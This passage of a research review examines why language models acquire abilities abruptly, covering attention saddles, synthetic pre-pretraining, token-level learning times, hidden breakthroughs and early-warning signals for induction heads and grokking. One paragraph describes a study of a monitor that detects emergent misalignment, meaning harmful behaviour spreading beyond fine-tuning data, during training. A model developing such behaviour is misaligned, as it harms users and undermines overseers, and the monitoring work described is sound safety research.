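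$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial z} = \alpha(1-\alpha).$$

The rate is 0.25 at an attention share of 50 per cent but about 0.01 at 1 per cent, so a token whose share has fallen that low during training can regain attention only slowly.

Measurements during training fit this explanation. In the modified models, the lower layers learned to attend to earlier copies at the usual time, but attention in the upper layers became sharp after 20 per cent of training instead of 3 per cent. After 3 per cent of training, the normal models already depended heavily on their upper-layer attention patterns. Removing those patterns at that point raised perplexity by 82 in the normal models and by only 0.35 in the modified ones.

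The benefit depended on size and architecture. Perplexity fell by only 0.13 in models with 700 million parameters, and by only 0.02 in a design similar to LLaMA, a widely used family of open models. The LLaMA-like design benefited so little mainly because its feedforward blocks are gated, meaning they multiply two signals together. Gated blocks add less to the hidden states early in training, so the upper layers are less likely to settle on unstable features.

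Too little attention learning can therefore delay one ability while another part of the network learns attention too soon. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure when particular abilities appeared, and their measure of copying in the lower layers isn't an induction score. But their result is a reason not to speed up attention learning everywhere. The saddle account describes how attention escapes from a nearly uniform state. On natural text, attention can also need to escape from a pattern that became sharp too early.

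### Practising on synthetic data before text

If synthetic tasks and natural text share a bottleneck, training on one should help with the other. In synthetic pre-pretraining, a network trains on artificial sequences before any text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used 12 by 12 grids with cells in ten colours. Each sequence's update rule was a randomly initialised neural network, so the model had to infer the rule from context. After 164 million tokens of this data, they replaced the embeddings and output layer, kept everything else, and started training on text.

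After this practice, a 1.6-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 13.8 on web text, compared with 14.7 without it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on a different text corpus matched the final perplexity of its counterpart without the practice 1.6 times faster. The practice also worked better than adding ten times as much natural text.

Lee and colleagues traced much of the benefit to attention. Resetting the attention weights before the text stage removed more of the gain than resetting any other part. On web text, keeping the feedforward weights hurt performance. After the practice, heads that look for earlier occurrences of the current token were 22 times as common as in untrained networks. This gives some support to the idea of a shared bottleneck, because a model could begin text training with part of the induction circuit already in place.

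Later results make the gain look less general. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of these experiments with 400-million-parameter models and found a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity. They then started the token embeddings from random values with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 1. This improved the model without practice by 9 per cent, and the difference between the two models disappeared, so the practice may have partly compensated for poor starting values. Lee and colleagues had found almost no benefit from other starting weights, including a formula that imitates the attention of trained transformers, but changing the attention weights doesn't rule out an effect of the embeddings.

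Stern and colleagues also varied the amount of text. Practice added to the text training helped models that saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but at 1 billion tokens the benefit was gone under the best initialisation. When total computation was equal, practice never gave a lower loss than training only on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The same was true for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

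These results count against synthetic practice as a way to save computation, but they are a weaker test of the shared bottleneck. Induction heads form so early in a long run that removing the delay entirely might hardly change the final loss. Short runs could be different. For the batch size and context length that Stern and colleagues used with their two smallest amounts of text, Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives an onset of about 90 million tokens. Models that see 50 million tokens might therefore never form induction heads from text alone, and synthetic practice could supply them. This is speculative, because the formula comes from models trained with a different optimiser and Stern and colleagues didn't look for induction heads.

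Stern and colleagues found that models quickly got worse at the synthetic tasks after switching to text. Mixing the synthetic data into the text throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve the loss on text. However, a model that has forgotten how to predict an automaton may still have the attention patterns it learned from that task. Stern and colleagues consider this possibility, but they point out that models that practised on computer code also got worse at code, even though code and ordinary text share many tokens.

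A better test of the bottleneck is to measure when particular abilities appear. Baherwani and colleagues did this on a small scale, training 160-million-parameter models on text for 5,000 steps with four seeds. They first trained some models on cellular automata and others on sequences of matching brackets. In-context repetition appeared earlier after either kind of training, even when the tokens used for it were counted. Pattern completion showed no consistent benefit. Indirect object identification appeared in one model trained first on automata, but not in its counterparts with the same seed. Four seeds are too few to say much about abilities whose timing varies so widely, but in-context repetition, which improved most clearly, is the ability closest to what induction heads do.

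### Why does model size matter here but not for induction heads?

In the fifty Pythia runs, larger models acquired abilities earlier on average, but Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads start to form. These findings can both be right, because the onset is when the prefix-matching score starts to rise, while when an ability emerges also depends on how fast the model improves after that.

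Some abilities also need more than an induction head. When Baherwani and colleagues trained their own 160-million-parameter models, none learned the copying prompt within 5,000 steps, although Pythia models of this size have induction heads by step 1,000. They note that the different text corpus may be partly responsible.

The range of model sizes also matters, because very small models may learn late, or not at all, for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. Baherwani and colleagues included models with 14 and 31 million parameters, whereas the smallest model in Aoyama and colleagues' comparison of sizes had 50 million.

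Baherwani and colleagues think that larger models learn attention patterns sooner partly because they have more heads, any of which may start near a useful pattern by chance. More heads helped on both of their synthetic tasks. On the linear maps, a network with 128 one-dimensional heads still learned quickly, while adding layers often prevented learning. But in the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues, extra heads made the plateau slightly longer. Extra heads may help most when a network must find one combination of positions among thousands, and much less when a single token already provides a useful signal. Measuring prefix-matching scores and points of emergence in the same fifty Pythia runs would show whether larger models start learning these abilities earlier or just finish sooner.

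## Why is the pretraining loss smooth if many things are learned abruptly?

In the fifty Pythia runs, the probability of a correct answer could jump between two neighbouring checkpoints, yet a language model's average loss falls smoothly for most of training. The average covers so many tokens that sudden improvements on different tokens at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

### Adding up sudden drops

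Suppose a model has four skills to learn, each responsible for a quarter of the loss that training can remove. It learns them around steps 100, 200, 400 and 800. Each drop follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and goes from 10 to 90 per cent complete in 44 steps. If the removable loss starts at 1 and $\tau_k$ is the midpoint of drop $k$, the loss at step $t$ is

$$L(t) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{1}{1 + e^{(t-\tau_k)/10}}.$$

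This curve is a staircase. Between steps 450 and 750, for example, it hardly moves from 0.25.

We can replace the four drops with 1,000 smaller ones, again of equal size and width. Their midpoints start at step 100 and follow a power law, with a fraction $100/t$ of them falling after step $t$. Half the midpoints therefore fall between steps 100 and 200, and another quarter between 200 and 400.

| Step | Loss with 4 drops | Loss with 1,000 drops |
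|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 700 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The curve with 1,000 drops is close to $100/t$ and has no plateaus after the first drops begin. At step 300, about 50 drops are under way at once. Individual drops become visible only after about step 2,100, and by then each one lowers the loss by 0.001.

A smooth loss curve is compatible with abrupt learning but isn't evidence for it, because many skills that each improved gradually could add up to the same curve. To find out which is happening, researchers have to examine smaller parts of the loss.

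### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn in this piecemeal way. They call each indivisible skill or piece of knowledge a quantum, which a model has either learned or not. Their quantization hypothesis is that models learn the most useful quanta first and that the frequency with which text requires each quantum follows a power law. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens that need quantum $k$, then

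$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, a model that has learned the first $n$ has a remaining removable loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Suppose also that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth quantum is needed about one twenty-fifth as often as the first, so it takes 25 times as long. After $S$ steps, the removable loss is then

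$$L(S) - L_\infty \propto S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)},$$

which for $\alpha = 0.4$ means that each doubling of the training time removes 18 per cent of what is left.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. Each input contains a marker for the subtask and 100 random bits, and the answer is the parity of three bits specific to that subtask. On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

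The theory predicted the exponent less accurately than the overall pattern. It gave 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was 0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected, with learning time proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$, but this alone would raise the predicted exponent to only 0.35.

For natural text, Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of different-sized Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. On most, it improved at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that predicting these tokens takes several quanta. They call these tokens polygenic, like traits that depend on many genes. Because the comparisons are between models of different sizes, they don't show whether one model learns suddenly during training.

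They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate the same skill. In one group, the tokens continued a numerical sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. The difference is within their estimated error of at least 0.2, but the method gave −1.1 on the parity data, where the true exponent was −1.4, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

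Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They had only one training run for each model size, so some apparent jumps could be noise. They also acknowledge that a gradual process might explain the polygenic tokens more simply.

### When does a model learn each token?

Within single training runs, Chang and colleagues found that the loss on an individual token in its context often rises or falls suddenly, and that these changes are surprisingly consistent between runs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, asked whether such changes add up to the whole loss curve. They used more than 110 training runs:

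| What varied | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One main run with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 runs with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 runs with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

For the main run, they recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set at many checkpoints, then fitted a sigmoid to each token's curve:

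$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}\right]$$

The learning time $\tau_i$ is the midpoint of the drop in loss, $\Delta_i$ its size, $\lambda_i$ its sharpness, and $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ the loss afterwards. The distribution of learning times, which Wang and colleagues call the learning-time spectrum, was close to a power law. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later.

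They then tested whether the timing of the drops was enough to explain the slope of the total loss. A token's learning pulse is the rate at which its loss falls, so it is near zero except during the drop. After shifting the pulses so that their midpoints coincided, Wang and colleagues found that tokens learned at different times had pulses of very similar shape. They replaced all of them with a single average pulse $g$. If $p(\tau)$ is the learning-time spectrum, the total loss should then fall at the rate

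$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(t-\tau)\, d\tau.$$

The result closely matched the measured slope. The same calculation also worked for loss plotted against the amount of data or the size of the model. According to this account, the loss falls more slowly late in training because fewer tokens are dropping at once, not because each drop is slower. Loss deceleration, in which better predictions on some tokens are offset by worse predictions on others, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

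On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first and tokens from code last. It also learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that require a long context later than those it could predict from a few preceding words.

### Does the sigmoid create the step?

Fitting a sigmoid gives every token a learning time, whether or not its loss dropped suddenly. If a token's loss fell in a straight line from step 0 to step 1,000, the best-fitting sigmoid would still have its midpoint at step 500. Evidence that a token was learned abruptly has to come from how narrow the drop is and how well the sigmoid fits compared with a gradual curve.

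The fits' agreement with the total loss can't settle this either. If each fitted curve closely follows its token's loss, the average of the fits must closely follow the average loss, whatever type of curve is used. Replacing the individual pulses with a shared one is a stronger test, but it mainly shows that differences in pulse shape matter little when the learning times are spread widely enough.

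Wang and colleagues compared the same tokens in three runs with different random seeds and found drops at similar times, so random fluctuations can't explain most of the pattern. They allowed the fitted curves to rise as well as fall, so the method didn't force every token to improve. The average pulse had nearly the same shape for web text, mathematics and code. In four small models without the mixture-of-experts design used in many of the larger ones, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variation in the slope of the loss, even with different data or a different tokenizer.

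They also trained a transformer on modular arithmetic problems with one to ten operations, with only the answer token counting towards the loss. The steps were easy to see here, as the loss on an answer stayed near the level of guessing, then dropped and settled near zero. When all problem lengths were equally common, the total loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. This supports the claim that the distribution of difficulty shapes the total curve.

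For natural text, the case for narrow steps relies more on examples. Wang and colleagues reject the idea that each token's loss follows its own power law, because the curves they show don't look like power laws. Their larger gallery contains 50 tokens spread across the training run, but they selected tokens with a strong signal. A more decisive test would fit a sigmoid and a gradual curve to some of each token's checkpoints, then compare how well the two predict the rest. They don't report one. Their results make it likely that many tokens are learned abruptly, but don't establish what share are.

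### Using learning times to speed up training

Learning times can also help select training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens of candidate training data. They then ranked text samples by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked samples and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones, the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

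This result shows that some data are more useful at a particular stage of training, but it could occur without abrupt learning. In a second experiment, the researchers modelled the loss on each whole sample as a smooth power law and repeatedly chose the samples predicted to have the most improvement left. This made training about 12 per cent faster, a similar gain to the first experiment's.

On the arithmetic problems, the researchers could target the data more precisely. Moving 10 percentage points of the training mixture to problems that the reference model had learned shortly after the current step made the model reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The drops in loss came earlier but weren't steeper. One reason for the much smaller gain on text may be that researchers have to add or remove whole samples, and each sample contains tokens that are learned at many different times.

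### Breakthroughs hidden within a token's loss

Even the loss on a single token can hide sudden changes. If predicting the token takes several skills, its curve may have several overlapping drops and look gradual. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method to separate them called POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It attributes changes in a token's loss to movement in particular directions through the space of parameters:

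1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss surface curves most strongly, leaving out directions already found.
2. Between checkpoints, measure how far training moved the parameters along each direction. Multiply this by the slope of each token's loss in that direction, and add a small correction for curvature.
3. Add up the results over time to get a separate curve for each token and direction.
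4. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

If $b$ is a direction of length 1 and $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$, the main part of the calculation for token $x$ is

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \bigl(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\bigr)\,\bigl(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\bigr).$$

For example, if the slope of the token's loss along $b$ is 0.5 and the parameters move by −0.2 in that direction, the token's loss falls by about 0.1. If movement in another direction raises it by 0.1 at the same time, the token's total loss stays flat.

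Kangaslahti and colleagues first used POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. In 457 + 268, the tens digit of the answer depends on 5 + 6 and on the 1 carried from 7 + 8. When they grouped answer digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly reflected the digits' positions, and at most 51 per cent of the digits in any group required a carry. In the best POLCA group, 97 per cent did, compared with 79 per cent in the best group from an older method that attributes loss changes to individual parameters.

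POLCA had more chances to find a good set of groups in this comparison because it produced groups for many directions. But the older method also had 50 sets to choose from, so the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference.

The researchers also counted hidden breakthroughs, defined as those that begin after the ordinary loss has flattened, here at step 1,000. They found them in 35.5 per cent of POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, even a gradual or noisy one, so the count shows when the largest change occurred but not how abrupt it was.

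When the directions were random, only 3.1 per cent of the groups had hidden breakthroughs, so the definition doesn't just find late changes in any direction. However, random directions still produced a group in which 90 per cent of the digits required a carry, so separating the loss by direction seems to reveal the carrying skill even without carefully chosen directions.

For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer, 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions along which the average loss fell, and for 22 of these they could describe at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical pattern. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The curves for several groups changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens remained smooth.

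In one direction, when the loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it tended to rise on similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list, and vice versa. The falls were generally larger than the rises. Two sudden changes that happen at the same time can therefore still disappear from the average loss, because they cancel out.

The English results come from selected curves in one small model, and the researchers refined the group labels by hand. The method is hard to scale up because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations.

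Dividing a test into more specific cases can also reveal hidden changes. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) did this for agreement errors such as "the key to the cabinets are", where the verb agrees with the nearest noun instead of the subject. Models took longer to start preferring singular verbs after singular nouns when the tokenizer split the verb into two tokens. This is probably because a model can choose a one-token verb from the previous token alone, but needs the previous two tokens to predict the second part of a split verb. Averaging the cases makes these separate changes look like gradual progress.

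### Why induction shows in the total loss

The effect of a new skill on the total loss depends on how many tokens it helps predict. If the loss on a share $f$ of tokens falls by an average of $\delta$, the total loss falls by $f\delta$. If induction heads lowered the loss by an average of 0.5 nats on the roughly 40 per cent of tokens in the Pile that complete a repeated pair, the total loss would fall by 0.2 nats. A skill that helps predict only one token in 10,000 would lower the total loss by 0.0003 nats, even if the loss on that token fell by 3 nats.

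The smoothness of the total loss also depends on whether the drops for different tokens happen at the same time. Common words account for many tokens, but a model can learn to predict each word separately, so the drops in their loss can come at different times. Predictions of repeated pairs all depend on the same induction circuit, so the loss on many otherwise unrelated tokens falls together when that circuit forms.

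On most synthetic tasks, nearly every prediction depends on the same component, so the total loss stalls until the network learns it. In the parity data of Michaud and colleagues, the loss would plateau if a network were trained on one subtask, but the average loss falls smoothly when it is trained on 500 subtasks of unequal frequency.

A language model may be stuck on thousands of rare skills while it improves at others, so the lack of long plateaus in the total pretraining loss is not evidence against the mechanisms found in synthetic tasks.

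### Are attention saddles behind the steps?

A sudden drop in a token's loss doesn't show which part of the network had kept the loss high. The networks that Michaud and colleagues trained on parity had a single hidden layer and no attention, yet their loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped. Sudden drops in a language model's loss on individual tokens could likewise come from its feedforward layers, or from a fact that appears too rarely for the model to learn it sooner.

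Wang and colleagues could line up early and late drops by shifting them in time, without stretching them. If skills were independent and rare ones took longer only because their gradients are weaker, then under plain gradient descent a skill ten times rarer would have a plateau ten times as long and a drop ten times as slow. The matching widths fit better with the model having to learn something else before it can learn the late tokens. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that quanta may build on one another. This evidence isn't conclusive, because optimizers such as Adam partly compensate for weak gradients.

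Comparing architectures would test the role of attention more directly. Michaelov and colleagues found a close match between transformers and two architectures without attention, which suggests that attention doesn't determine when models learn most tokens. Researchers could fit learning times to all three architectures and look for tokens that the transformer learns at a different time from the other two. They could then use the patching method of Baherwani and colleagues to check whether a change in attention caused the drop in loss on those tokens.

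## Can the onset be forecast within a training run?

Most sudden changes in a language model barely affect its total loss, so the loss is of little use for predicting them. But some internal structures form before the abilities that depend on them, as previous-token heads form before induction heads. If the delay is regular, researchers could use the structure to predict when the ability will appear.

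### Forecasts and late alarms

A forecast gives a range of times for an event before the event happens. Judging one takes three numbers: how long before the event it comes, how often the event falls inside the range, and how often the method raises an alarm in runs where the event never happens. For a single run and for a group of runs, the first and last are

$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{alarm}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{eventless runs with an alarm}}{\text{all eventless runs}}.$$

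*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm for emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the data a model was fine-tuned on. Only 2 per cent of the checkpoints below the danger threshold set off the alarm, but its median lead was zero steps. The alarm therefore detects the onset rather than forecasting it, which is useful for stopping a run but not for planning one.

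Correlation can mislead in the same way. An alarm that goes off at the moment of the event ranks the runs perfectly from earliest to latest but gives no advance warning. Howe therefore reports both ranking and lead time, and criticizes earlier work on warning signs for not scoring them as forecasts.

### Thirty runs of one small model

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on text with repeated passages, varying only the random seed. A formula based on batch size and context length, like that of Aoyama and colleagues, therefore predicts the same onset for all of them. The synthetic language used one fixed table of token pairs, and the distance between a passage and its copy varied. Howe's first design used a fixed distance, which accidentally let a head copy from a set number of positions back without matching any tokens.

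The event occurred when the loss on the second copy of a random sequence was at least 2 nats lower than on the first, at two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when any first-layer head reached a previous-token score of 0.10.

The events came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarms came a median of 975 steps earlier, with a range of 825 to 1,125. Howe compared the order of the alarms with the order of the events using Spearman's rank correlation,

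$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between run $i$'s places in the two orders and $n$ is the number of runs. The result was 0.977, which means that a run's two places typically differed by about two out of thirty.

A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, had the same rank correlation. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run the loss crossed it 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the two methods by correlation alone and acknowledges that this was the wrong test.

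To turn alarms into forecasts, Howe measured the errors on 15 of the runs and used them to set a margin for the other 15. The resulting ranges were about 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 held-out runs. Without the alarm, someone who had seen the earlier runs could have predicted before training began that the event would come between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm narrows that window from 1,750 steps to about 300, but it comes only when the run is about 85 per cent of the way to the event.

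Howe then fixed the forecast range at 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and recorded this rule in a public code repository before training new models. In the first blind test, the models were wider and the text had less repetition, and all ten events fell within the forecast range. In the second, Howe replaced the table of token pairs, and nine of the ten events fell within the range.

### Runs in which the ability cannot form

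Measuring a false-alarm rate requires runs in which the event never happens, and ordinary training rarely produces them. Howe deliberately created such runs, using the ten models trained without repeated passages and five more one-layer models, which are too shallow to form the circuit.

None of the 15 triggered an alarm. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the ten two-layer models anyway, but the highest previous-token scores in those models were between 0.036 and 0.061. In this language the next token depends only on the current one, so attending to the previous token doesn't help prediction unless passages repeat.

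That made the test too easy, so Howe built a "trap" language to challenge the rule. In this language, the token before the current one selects which of two probability distributions the next token comes from, so a previous-token head improves predictions even when nothing repeats. Howe trained ten models on a version without repetition, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten, at steps ranging from 650 to 4,400.

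Requiring both a previous-token head and a small early gain on repeated sequences at the same evaluation fixed the problem. Howe had specified this combination in advance. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked trap-language runs, and in the ten runs where induction heads could form, it perfectly predicted the order in which the runs formed them, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither sign is reliable alone. The early gain caused brief false alarms in two trap-language runs, and in the original language its timing was unrelated to when induction heads formed ($\rho = -0.03$).

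Across all the experiments, the suitable alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. This is encouraging, but 33 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 9 per cent.

Natural text is more like the trap language than the original one, because attending to the previous token also helps a model predict common three-token phrases. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, some first-layer heads began attending more to the previous token while the model was learning such phrases. The combined alarm is therefore the one worth testing in pretraining, but Howe has tested it only on synthetic languages.

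### An alarm at 84 per cent of the way

The fixed delay of 975 steps broke down when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the batch size, like halving the learning rate, made the delay about 2.3 times as long. The ratio between the two times was much steadier:

$$t_{\text{alarm}} \approx 0.843\, t_{\text{event}}, \qquad t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\, t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

Across 80 runs, the ratio of the alarm step to the event step ranged from 0.739 to 0.898, with the middle half between 0.825 and 0.865. Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so a third blind test followed at a new learning rate. The forecast placed the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and all five events fell within that range.

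We would expect a steady ratio if changing the settings slowed everything down by the same factor. Under gradient descent with very small steps, halving the learning rate doubles both the time to the alarm and the time to the event. This doesn't explain why the ratio is 0.84 rather than, say, 0.5. Howe hypothesizes that other things the model could be learning compete for the gradient.

The proportional rule is also less precise than the fixed rule. For an alarm at step 5,500, it puts the event between steps 6,105 and 7,480, a window of almost 1,400 steps. The fixed rule's window was 300 steps, and the events in all 30 original runs fell within a span of 1,750 steps. So the proportional rule still works when the learning rate changes, but it is much less useful for telling one seed from another.

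It also requires frequent measurements. If the event comes at step 1,000, the alarm condition is first met at about step 843, which leaves 157 steps. A checkpoint has to fall in that window, so neighbouring checkpoints $c_k$ and $c_{k+1}$ must satisfy

$$\frac{c_{k+1}}{c_k} < \frac{1}{0.843} \approx 1.19.$$

This takes about 14 checkpoints for every tenfold increase in the number of steps. Even then, the first checkpoint after the alarm condition is met could come just before the event. To guarantee at least half the lead, the ratio has to be below about 1.09, which takes 26 checkpoints per tenfold increase, or one every 78 steps near step 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Researchers who control a training run can avoid the problem by measuring the heads during training, without saving every set of parameters.

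### What public models can test

Howe checked whether the precursor comes first in five Pythia models, and then in OLMo and OLMo-2. Each family has a checkpoint with a previous-token head but without the full ability:

| Model family | Checkpoint | Previous-token score | Gain on a repeated sequence | Ability first seen at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion |
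| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion |

The order is the same in all three families, which is good evidence that the precursor comes first in models trained on natural text. However, the observations barely test the timing rule. In Pythia, the score had already passed 0.10 by step 512, so the proportional rule predicts the event by about step 700. The event occurred between steps 512 and 1,000, so it could have fit the forecast or come up to 300 steps late. For OLMo-2, the rule predicts the event by 1.36 billion tokens, but the observations only place it between 1 and 21 billion.

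Forecasts for single seeds are even harder to check. All five Pythia models acquired the ability between the same two checkpoints, so there was no order to predict. Van der Wal and colleagues released ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, so Howe's further objection that public families offer only one run per setting isn't quite true, but the checkpoints for those seeds are just as far apart. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* describes another six seeds at 160 million parameters, with step counts that double between checkpoints for most of the run. Newer releases don't necessarily help. OLMo 3 has no public checkpoints from the period in which models begin to learn word forms, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

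An older collection, which Howe didn't use, is a better candidate. Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre on large models, trained five small and five medium GPT-2 models with different seeds and released more than 600 checkpoints for each. Five runs per size is few but could be enough for a first test, because a random guess would order all five correctly only 1 time in 120.

### Signals that need no known precursor

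Howe's forecasts depend on knowing which circuit forms first. For most abilities nobody knows this, so a general sign of an approaching transition would be more useful. Researchers have looked for one mainly in grokking, where training accuracy is already perfect and so can't be used to predict whether the network will generalise.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps and the validation accuracy at step 10,000. Maps of the two measures across these combinations looked similar, which suggests that early oscillations help predict whether a network will grok. The oscillations don't indicate when it will grok, and the comparison has no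 error rate. High learning rates can also increase oscillations without causing grokking.

A second signal uses pairs of training batches. If the loss surface is nearly flat, it hardly matters whether a network trains on batch A and then batch B or the other way round. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured the difference between the resulting parameters, $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$:

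$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert\, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches and $\eta$ is the step size. The alarm goes off when $D$ reaches ten times its starting value and also exceeds 20. Xu tested it on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on a task of tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Whenever the alarm went off in a run that grokked, it did so before grokking, often with more than 90 per cent of the wait still to come. It missed one of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked.

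The alarm comes long before grokking but gives little indication of when grokking will happen. In three bracket runs with the same learning rate, it went off at step 200 each time, and the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a lower learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm was the last to grok. Xu reports that lead time follows a power law in the grokking time, with an excellent fit on SCAN, but the formula needs the grokking time as an input, so it can't be used to forecast it. A close relationship is also inevitable, because lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, and the alarm usually comes early. False alarms are also possible, since Xu mentions that curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in modular-arithmetic runs that never grokked, which would satisfy the tenfold condition.

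Spectral signals measure how variation spreads across directions in the hidden states or parameter updates. In Xu's experiments, the share of weight movement along the main direction began to fall before grokking on the bracket task, but on SCAN it was still rising afterwards. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a change in the gap between the strongest directions of recent updates came before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without it. Howe cites a study by Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer that found spectral warnings in four settings but reported neither lead times nor false-alarm rates.

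Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, do forecast a date. Their measure $\tilde{H}$ is the logarithm of the effective rank of the hidden states, divided by the logarithm of their dimension. In a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, it fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time of grokking, which corresponds to a drop in effective rank from about 44 to 19. They estimate the remaining number of steps as

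$$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde{H} - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

The 95 per cent range is about 6,000 steps either way, in runs that took 14,360 steps on average. They emphasise a much smaller error of around 4 per cent, but that is for forecasts made one step before grokking. They also report an average warning time of more than 12,000 steps, counted from when the forecast first came within 20 per cent of the truth. But at the starting value of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps for every run, which is close to the average. An early forecast within 20 per cent therefore doesn't show that the measure can tell a fast run from a slow one.

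Truong and colleagues also report a false alarm. In a network without attention, $\tilde{H}$ fell to 0.15, far below the threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

The local learning coefficient, which Hoogland and colleagues used to divide training into stages, also requires no advance knowledge of the circuit. In their language model, a boundary at step 6,500 came 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads formed. But they found the boundaries only after training, from a smoothed version of the whole curve. During a run, a researcher can't tell a lasting plateau from a brief pause until training has continued for longer.

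The evidence from grokking has the same weakness. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) averaged 100 runs of a small network and found that the coefficient peaked before generalisation, then fell as validation accuracy rose. Although they computed it from training data alone, it closely followed the validation loss. They didn't test how well it forecasts generalisation. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) compared the coefficient with the waiting time in 168 networks that grokked. The relation was weak, and it used the coefficient's value after grokking, which wouldn't be available for a forecast. On a second task, the direction of the relation depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

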